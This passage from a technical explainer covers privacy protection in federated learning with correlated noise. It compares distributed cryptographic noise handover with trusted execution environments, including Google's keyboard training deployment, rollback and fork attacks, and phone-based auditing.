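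The comparison also changes how ε is calculated. Bienstock and colleagues used amplification by random sampling to calculate ε for the distributed discrete Gaussian, but not for their own mechanism. The distributed discrete Gaussian's ε therefore doesn't hold against a server that knows who takes part.

This favours the baseline. Each round samples 40 of 3,400 people, or 1.2%, and by Apple's rule of thumb, keeping the sample secret could make ε up to about nine times smaller. Without that reduction, the baseline would need more noise for the same ε and would be less accurate. The 4 to 6 points therefore probably underestimate how much accuracy correlated noise adds when neither method can rely on secret sampling.

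The calculation for next-word prediction was also stricter than necessary. The 342,477 people in the data could fill more than 8,500 cohorts of 40, so nobody had to take part twice in about 2,050 rounds. The optimised matrix still allowed for six contributions per person because its settings came from earlier work. Limiting everyone to one contribution would have cut the required noise variance to roughly a sixth.

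The training settings also make the exact size of the gain uncertain. The paper lists the same learning rates and momentum for both tasks, although one model classifies images and the other predicts words. Settings that suit correlated noise may work less well with independent noise, so tuning each method separately could have narrowed the gap.

The gain is also larger than in the earlier central experiments, where DP-FTRL beat amplified DP-SGD by only about 2 points on the same next-word task at an ε of about 18. The two sets of experiments used different cohort sizes, matrices and limits on participation, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up.

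Cohorts of 40 are much smaller than the 6,500 phones in a typical round of Google's keyboard training. A round that large could tolerate about 160 times as much noise at similar accuracy and so reach a much smaller ε. The advantage of correlated noise should carry over to large cohorts, but it would appear at different values of ε, so the gain for a real keyboard can't be determined from these results.

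Finally, the models were trained in simulations on a single machine, so the accuracy figures don't reflect the effects of slow connections, phones that are available only at night, or clients that drop out during a handover.

### What each client has to send

The table shows how much data each client sends in one round and the computing time for the handover. Bienstock and colleagues calculated both for cohorts of 64, because the secure aggregation software they compared with requires a power of two.

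| Task and noise | Packed handover | Handover without packing | Secure aggregation alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, tree | 25.1 MB | 11.4 GB | 16.2 MB | 0.41 s |
| Next word, optimised matrix | 4.68 GB | 2.13 TB | 16.2 MB | 7.69 s |
| Characters, tree | 5.73 MB | 2.61 GB | 4.07 MB | 0.09 s |
| Characters, optimised matrix | 828 MB | 379 GB | 4.07 MB | 3.34 s |

Secure aggregation took about 0.06 seconds for either model. All these times were measured on a server processor, so a phone would probably take longer.

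The optimised matrix requires much more communication than the tree because it needs more old noise vectors. With the tree, a cohort passes on at most 11 vectors in a run of 2,048 rounds. With the optimised matrix, it passes on the noise of every earlier round, so the handover grows throughout training and reaches 4.68 GB near the end. The tree is slightly less accurate, but the reduction in communication clearly outweighs that loss, and Bienstock and colleagues recommend the tree for practical use.

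Even 25.1 MB is too low for a whole round. It matches the formula for passing on old noise, which takes nine numbers per secret for 11 vectors of 4.05 million parameters, at four bytes per number, divided among 64 clients. But each client must also share its own update and fresh noise with its cohort. By the paper's formula, packed sharing takes three numbers per secret, and this work isn't divided because every client has its own vectors. The update and the noise add about 49 MB each. A client would then send about 122 MB per round, 7.5 times as much as with secure aggregation alone.

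Larger cohorts reduce only the first part. For the handwriting model, the first version of the paper estimated that increasing the cohort from 40 to 20,000 clients would shrink the handover from 24 MB to 60 KB with tree noise, and from 2.1 GB to 4.3 MB with the optimised matrix. At that scale, even the optimised matrix becomes practical. But each client would still need about 24 MB to share its own update and noise, and would have to prepare a separate encrypted message for each of the 20,000 clients in the next cohort.

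BLT noise, which Google uses for its keyboard models, could in principle shrink the handover, since four buffers would replace the tree's 11 vectors. Bienstock and colleagues write that their protocol can easily use it, but they didn't test it because the code was not public. The buffers may cause the same trouble as in secure stateful aggregation, because shares, like ciphertexts, work only with whole numbers.

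The encryption-based protocol of Ball and colleagues sends less data, as Bienstock's group expected. For a model with ten million parameters, it needs roughly 69 MB per phone per round, while sharing one update and one noise vector in packed form would take about 240 MB before any handover. Secret sharing has the advantage that the hidden noise is secure however much computing power an attacker has, so a faster algorithm for lattice problems would not expose it. The encrypted channels between clients still rely on ordinary cryptography.

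The first version of the paper also considers keeping the old noise on the server in masked form and having the clients pass on only the mask. The objection given there is that the server could then learn more than it should by leaving out a noise vector that should be included, or multiplying a masked sum by a factor of its choice, when it feeds the masked noise back into secure aggregation. Ball and colleagues avoid this by tying the clients' decryption messages to one particular combination of the stored values.

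### Colluding clients and missing clients

With the settings that give these overheads, colluders and dropouts together must make up less than a third of every cohort. A 40% dropout rate, the highest in the Dordis tests, would exceed this limit. If too few clients complete the handover, the next cohort can't reconstruct the old noise and has to stop.

Dropouts within the limit leave the cancellation intact, as in secure stateful aggregation, but they weaken privacy. If a third of the clients leave or reveal their noise, only two thirds of the planned variance remains secret, and ρ rises by half. Bienstock and colleagues estimate that ε would also rise by about half. A small ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ, however, so its increase is closer to 22%. Clients can compensate by adding 50% more variance from the start, which is a small increase compared with the reduction in variance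 from correlated noise over a long training run.

Colluders may also send false shares. The proof shows that they can shift the server's result only by an amount that doesn't depend on anyone else's data. The shift can ruin the model, but it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The first version included a check that would detect such tampering and stop the training. The published protocol omits this check, so the risk to accuracy remains.

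Small cohorts are more likely to exceed the limit on colluders. If 10% of the population colludes and cohorts of 40 are drawn at random, the average cohort contains four colluders. The chance that a cohort contains 14 or more is about one in 54,000 for a single round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 2,048 rounds is almost 4%. For a cohort of several thousand, the chance of exceeding the limit is negligible. These figures assume that the server draws cohorts honestly. The proof assumes that the limit holds in every round, but the server chooses the cohorts, so the mechanism would need something like Lotto to stop a dishonest operator from filling a cohort with colluders.

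### Correlated noise when the participants stay

Cohorts need to pass noise to each other only because phones join and leave during training. Two later papers study settings where participants stay for the whole training, which makes the noise much easier to keep.

*Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) studies training without a server. Each participant improves its own copy of the model, sends it to its neighbours in a network and averages the copies it receives. The paper's method, MAFALDA-SGD, correlates noise across rounds separately for each participant. A participant can remember its earlier noise draws and subtract part of them later without telling anyone.

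Calculating the privacy guarantee is harder, because an attacker sees messages from many participants that partly repeat one another. Bellet and colleagues apply the matrix mechanism by writing everything the attacker knows as one matrix times the updates plus another matrix times the noise. The two matrices depend on whether the attacker sees every message or only those of a single participant. Bellet and colleagues had to extend earlier proofs, which covered only square matrices of a particular form. MAFALDA-SGD outperformed earlier serverless methods on artificial and real networks. However, its guarantee protects single records, while the distributed matrix mechanism protects all of a person's data.

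*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) uses three permanent servers to train on vertically split data, where organisations hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank and a credit card company might want to detect fraud together. Each organisation processes its data with its own model and splits the results into shares for the three servers, which train a joint model on the shares without access to the data. Different organisations run the servers, and the privacy proof assumes that all three follow the protocol and that at most one leaks the information it receives.

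Before training starts, the servers jointly generate shares of all the noise they will need. They then correlate the noise by multiplying it by the inverse of a public banded matrix. Each server does this on its own shares, so no server ever has access to the noise itself. Because the same servers remain until the end, none has to pass anything to a replacement.

A second version of the protocol uses independent noise and secret sampling instead. At the start of each pass through the data, the servers jointly shuffle the records so that none of them knows which records are in which batch. Jin and colleagues treat this as random subsampling, but they divide the shuffled data into batches and use each batch once per pass. Annamalai and colleagues found that the true ε for this procedure can be well above the calculated one. The version with correlated noise avoids this uncertainty and saves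 the time needed for shuffling, which can be considerable for large datasets.

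## Secure hardware as a substitute for the trusted server

Both protocols for distributed correlated noise use cryptography to keep old noise secret, which requires larger uploads from phones and a handover in every round. A company can instead leave the server's job unchanged and run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that runs code its operator cannot inspect or alter. If a program in a TEE collects the phones' data, adds the noise and releases only the noisy result, it can use the same correlated noise as a trusted server, but people then have to trust the hardware instead of the operator.

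*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed at Google that uses secure hardware in place of the trusted server. It attributes the accuracy gap to sampling and statefulness, as Daly and colleagues did a few months later. The two papers are not independent, since five of the later paper's six authors also worked on the earlier one. But the earlier paper cites evidence from the DP-FTRL experiments, in which DP-SGD without amplification, the method available to distributed training, did much worse than correlated noise.

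### How a phone can check a distant machine

A TEE encrypts its memory, so the operator's system software can read only encrypted data. It can also prove which program it runs, through a process called attestation. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the first software it loads. That software does the same for the next layer, and so on up to the application. The processor signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.

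A phone can compare these fingerprints with those of published code, and anyone can compile the source code to confirm that it produces the same fingerprint. Google also enters the fingerprints in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. Without the log, Google could show one program to outside reviewers and another to a particular phone.

Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to read the code to find out whether it protects privacy. Eichner and colleagues therefore try to keep the code inside the TEEs small by leaving scheduling and storage outside, where they handle only encrypted data.

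### From upload to noisy result

The central component is the ledger, a program in a TEE that holds the keys to all uploads. An upload passes through the system as follows:

1. The ledger generates a pair of keys, publishes one for encryption and keeps the other in protected memory.
2. A phone downloads the public key, the ledger's attestation and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the upload, their privacy settings and how often they may use it. One example allows a single noisy sum with ε of at most 1 and δ of at most 10⁻¹⁵.
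3. The phone checks the attestation and the policy, encrypts its data and binds the policy to the upload, so that nobody can swap it later. The phone can then go offline.
4. When a processing program in another TEE asks for the key, the ledger compares the program's attestation with the policy. If they match, it records the use and releases the key.
5. The program decrypts the uploads, clips them, adds them up and adds noise. Only the noisy result leaves the TEEs unencrypted.

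The program adds the noise instead of the phones, which removes several weaknesses of distributed privacy. If a dishonest operator surrounds Alice's upload with fake ones, the sum still contains all of the noise, not just her phone's small share. Dropouts don't reduce the noise either. The design also aims to protect people from an operator who breaks the rules, whereas distributed privacy usually assumes an honest-but-curious one.

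A company can even keep secret a program that transforms each person's data before clipping, because differential privacy holds whatever that data contains. The program must process each person's data separately and retain nothing from one person to the next. Otherwise, it could replace everyone's contribution with a copy of Alice's, and the noise would be far too small to hide her data.

### Two copies of one machine

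A TEE protects a program while it runs, but the operator still controls the power supply and the disks. To survive a crash, the program has to save its state on those disks. Encryption stops the operator from reading the saved state, but the operator can still load an old version of it (a rollback) or start two machines from the same version, each running as if it were the only one (a fork).

Suppose the saved state includes the seed for the noise, so two copies both draw noise of 6. The operator gives the first copy Alice's value, 5, along with fake clients that all hold 0. The second copy gets only fake clients.

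- The first copy releases 5 + 0 + 6 = 11.
- The second copy releases 0 + 6 = 6.

The noise protects Alice in either result alone, but the difference between them is exactly 5.

If each copy of the computation draws fresh noise, the operator has to do more work but can still reduce the noise by averaging the results. Averaging across 100 copies that process the same data cuts the noise's standard deviation to a tenth. The system therefore has to limit how often anyone can run the computation.

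Correlated noise makes this worse, because the extra copies don't need Alice's data. As in the attack on secure stateful aggregation, the operator can repeat a later round with fake clients to learn the noise of an earlier one. Each copy adds fresh noise, but this averages out over many copies. If the noise were independent across rounds, these copies would reveal nothing about earlier rounds.

Statefulness is also an obstacle for secure hardware, but for a different reason. A TEE can easily keep old noise secret, but it cannot verify on its own that its memory is up to date.

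Takagi and Hasegawa explain that restarting training from the beginning after every crash does not solve the problem, because phones cannot distinguish a real crash from a fake one. An operator could announce a crash and secretly continue the old run with fake clients, and the later rounds of that run would expose the noise of earlier ones. The privacy calculation would therefore have to count the whole planned run every time training restarted.

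Google runs the ledger on several TEEs that must agree on every change. They keep both the decryption keys and the record of past uses only in memory, so an operator who restarts them to wipe the record also destroys the keys, and the uploads can no longer be decrypted. The keys and the record are also lost if too many of the machines fail at once.

Daly and colleagues (2026) describe a further rule for model training. The program may release a result only if the key service, the successor of the ledger, records at the same moment which saved state belongs to that result. Suppose the program saves its state after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, a new machine may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, because the program has released no model since round 200. Resuming from an earlier state is not allowed, because the machine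 would release the round 200 model a second time, possibly with different noise.

### Hiding which uploads a round uses

In 2024, Daly and colleagues warned that sampling would also be a problem inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Some private training methods require that the operator's software, which passes data between the TEEs, not know which devices take part in a round.

Google's training system does not yet meet this requirement. According to the 2026 paper, the operator cannot read the uploads but can see which encrypted files each round uses, so the privacy guarantee cannot include amplification by sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest either shuffling the uploads in a way outsiders can verify or having the program fetch more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some. If it fetched 65,000 and used a random 6,500, the operator would know only that each had a 10%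 chance of being used. The program would have to read ten times as much data, and its timing and memory use would have to be the same whichever uploads it chose.

Still, TEEs help with one of the two conditions for amplification by sampling, which are that participants are chosen at random and that the choice stays secret. Phones alone meet neither, because they join when they happen to be charging and the server sees them join. Once all the uploads are in storage, a program can sample them at random regardless of when each phone was charging, but the choice is still not secret.

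Eichner and colleagues also mention that a TEE training on stored data could release only the final model, which might allow a stronger privacy guarantee for the same noise. Ordinary federated learning has to treat the model after every round as public, because phones receive it.

### Phones as auditors

Takagi and Hasegawa (2026) propose running DP-FTRL on a single server with a trusted execution environment (TEE). In their design, randomly chosen phones make sure that the server's state is current.

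Before training, a TEE draws the random seeds for all the noise and an identifier for the run. In the basic version, every client confirms this starting point. Each round then has five steps:

1. The server starts a new TEE from the encrypted starting state and gives it the history of the run. The history is a chain of signed records, each containing a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old record unnoticed.
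2. The TEE checks the chain and the proposed cohort, including whether each client has waited long enough since its last contribution. The latest record names the phones that have to audit this round.
3. Each auditor checks which code the TEE runs and whether it has already approved a TEE with the same history. If it hasn't, it signs.
4. When enough auditors have signed, the TEE chooses the next round's auditors at random and adds a new record to the chain.
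5. The cohort sends its encrypted updates, and the TEE releases their sum with correlated noise.

If the operator starts a second copy with the same history, the honest auditors refuse to sign again. With 129 auditors and a TEE that needs 86 signatures, two copies would need 172, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign for both. If 10% of all clients are corrupt, a random group of 129 contains about 13 of them, and the chance of drawing 43 or more corrupt clients in any of 10,000 rounds is below one in 100 million.

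Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors are enough for ten million clients and 10,000 rounds if 10% of the clients are corrupt and 10% of the auditors drop out. The risk of a successful fork and the risk that missing auditors stop the training are then each at most one in 100 million over the whole run. The risk of a fork adds to δ. Google's keyboard models have a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, which is a hundred times smaller than that limit, so keeping δ that low would take more auditors.

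The TEE draws the auditors from a pool that the operator supplies, and corrupt phones can make up a larger share of that pool when many phones are offline. If only half of all phones are available but these include every corrupt one, the corrupt share doubles from 10% to 20%, and the TEE needs a much larger group of auditors. The design also relies on a trustworthy directory to certify that the share of corrupt clients is no higher than assumed.

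Because the TEE adds the noise, corrupt clients and dropouts can't reduce it. If too many members of a cohort drop out, the round may produce no result, but training continues from the next record. A crash is harder to handle if it comes after the auditors have signed and before the TEE has written the new record, since honest auditors won't sign twice. Takagi and Hasegawa have the TEE choose the next auditors beforehand and store the choice encrypted, so that a replacement TEE can finish the same record. The choice is encrypted because an operator who could see it could keep causing crashes until the TEE picked a group full of colluders.

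The extra work for phones is small:

| Task | Phone receives | Phone sends |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a round | 5,038 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Contributing an update, in addition to the update itself | 5,194 bytes | 144 bytes |

These sizes don't depend on the model or the number of clients. If each of 10,000 rounds had 129 auditors and no phone audited twice, about one in eight of the ten million phones would have to audit. The protected code for managing the state has about 700 lines, not counting libraries, compared with 1,100 and 2,300 in two systems that use groups of machines.

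Takagi and Hasegawa built the auditing component on Intel hardware, but they report no training times or model accuracy. The accuracy should match that of central training, because the trusted execution environment (TEE) adds the same noise as a trusted server would. Training speed is harder to predict, because every round has to wait for signatures from dozens of phones.

### From counting words to training models

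Google first used its system for analytics, computing statistics about many devices rather than training a model. In March 2025, Google Research reported using it to find new words for Gboard. Phones upload words missing from their dictionaries. A program in a TEE counts them, adds noise to the counts and releases only the words whose noisy counts exceed a threshold, so rare and possibly private words stay hidden.

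The previous method used local differential privacy. It often took weeks, found little in languages with few users, and gave a weak guarantee (ε = 10 per device per day) against a server that looked at individual reports. The new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with an ε of ln 3, about 1.1, per device per week. Apart from any δ, one device's data can therefore make an outcome at most three times as likely over a week. The old guarantee allowed a factor of about 22,000 for a single day.

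*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the second deployment, which studies how people use AI features in Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. Users who have agreed to help improve the app upload some of their transcripts in encrypted form. Inside a TEE, Gemma 3, a language model with four billion parameters, sorts the transcripts by topic, such as reminders or business meetings. Google receives only noisy counts of the topics, with an ε of 1. The developers can change what they ask the language model without weakening the guarantee, because the noise protects the counts whatever the question is.

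Lagzdin and Ramage say that this ε protects each user. However, the system's technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), explains that the guarantee treats every upload as a separate unit. The ε therefore holds for a whole user only if the phone uploads once in the period the guarantee covers.

Analytics requires much less of the hardware than training. In these deployments, each upload contributes to a limited number of results, often just one, and no noise has to carry over between results. Training needs thousands of rounds, each dependent on the last. In December 2025, Ponomareva and colleagues wrote that analytics had been the main production use and called model training a "highly promising frontier".

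By September 2026, Google had trained production models for its keyboard, Gboard, this way. Daly and colleagues report that the new system has trained models of up to ten million parameters with DP-FTRL in TEEs. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it once, and 14 or more machines then do the training, including the updates that phones used to compute. The access policy contains the complete training program, which in a published example will not run if ρ would exceed 0.58.

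More people take part because their phones have less work to do. For a Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, whereas the old system reached 8.5 million devices in 38 days.

In the live test of an English model described earlier, each group had 3.5 million devices, so millions of people have typed with a model trained in secure hardware. The new model's ρ of 0.215 corresponds to an ε of at most about 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Daly and colleagues don't say whether Google later replaced the old model with it.

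This system is the first to train Google's keyboard models with correlated noise and a strong privacy guarantee that is also meant to hold against the operator. It does this by adding the noise centrally, which avoids the accuracy gap of distributed differential privacy without making distributed methods more accurate.

The hardware still limits the size of the models because the training system uses ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips common in machine learning. Slides that USENIX published in June 2026 report the same limit for Google's analysis of AI use, which processed up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch.

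### When the hardware fails

Someone who breaks secure aggregation in one round sees that round's updates, but someone who extracts the keys from Google's key service can read every stored upload that those keys protect. For keyboard models, the uploads now contain the training data itself. The keys expire, after 30 days in one example. But TEEs have no reliable clock, and Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who gives them the wrong time could keep old uploads readable for longer.

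Side channels are the best-documented weakness of TEEs. An operator who can't read a TEE's memory can still observe how long a computation takes, how large its messages are and which parts of memory it uses. On AMD's chips, the same content at the same memory address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so the operator can also tell when a value changes. Such leaks can defeat differential privacy without exposing any data directly. If the operator can infer from a computation's timing that the noise was 6, they can subtract 6 from the noisy result to recover the exact one.

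Cheu and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that Google's analytics system did not yet protect against side channels. Making every computation follow the same pattern can hide a program's memory use, but general methods for doing this are slow.

Physical attacks are harder to rule out. Eichner and colleagues exclude them because they require great skill and have no known defence. Since 2025, researchers have shown that equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory can defeat the protection of current chips, which weakens the argument that such attacks require great skill. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can do even more damage by making any program appear to be the approved one. Manufacturers can issue updates, and phones can reject outdated machines, but neither measure helps people whose data has already leaked.

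Takagi and Hasegawa recommend running the TEE in a rented cloud, where the operator can't physically access the machines. This is good advice for a small company, but Google owns its data centres and so has physical access to the machines in them.

People also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer and the operator are independent and do not collude. Eichner and colleagues argue that a breach would require both a flaw in the hardware and somebody at the operator who exploits it. This is a good defence against intruders and rogue employees, who must also get past the operator's other security measures. If the operator itself decides to look at the data, the hardware is the only remaining protection.

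The most convincing reply to flaws in secure hardware is to combine it with cryptography. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that researchers regularly find new side channels in TEEs and will probably find more. It describes a system at Google in which each phone sends one encrypted message and the server can decrypt only the noisy total. To do so, the server needs help from small groups of phones that hold the pieces required for decryption. The process runs in a TEE, but each person's data stays encrypted there, so a flaw in the chip alone would not expose it. Google plans to use the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work.

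This protection works for sums, which a server can compute without reading the individual terms. It doesn't carry over directly to Google's new training system, where the program has to read each person's data to compute an update. Phones could go back to computing the updates themselves and send them through a protocol like that of Ball and colleagues, while the TEE only checks the state, an option Takagi and Hasegawa consider. A leak from the chip would no longer expose anyone's update, but the phones would again have to supply the noise, and fake clients could leave theirs out.
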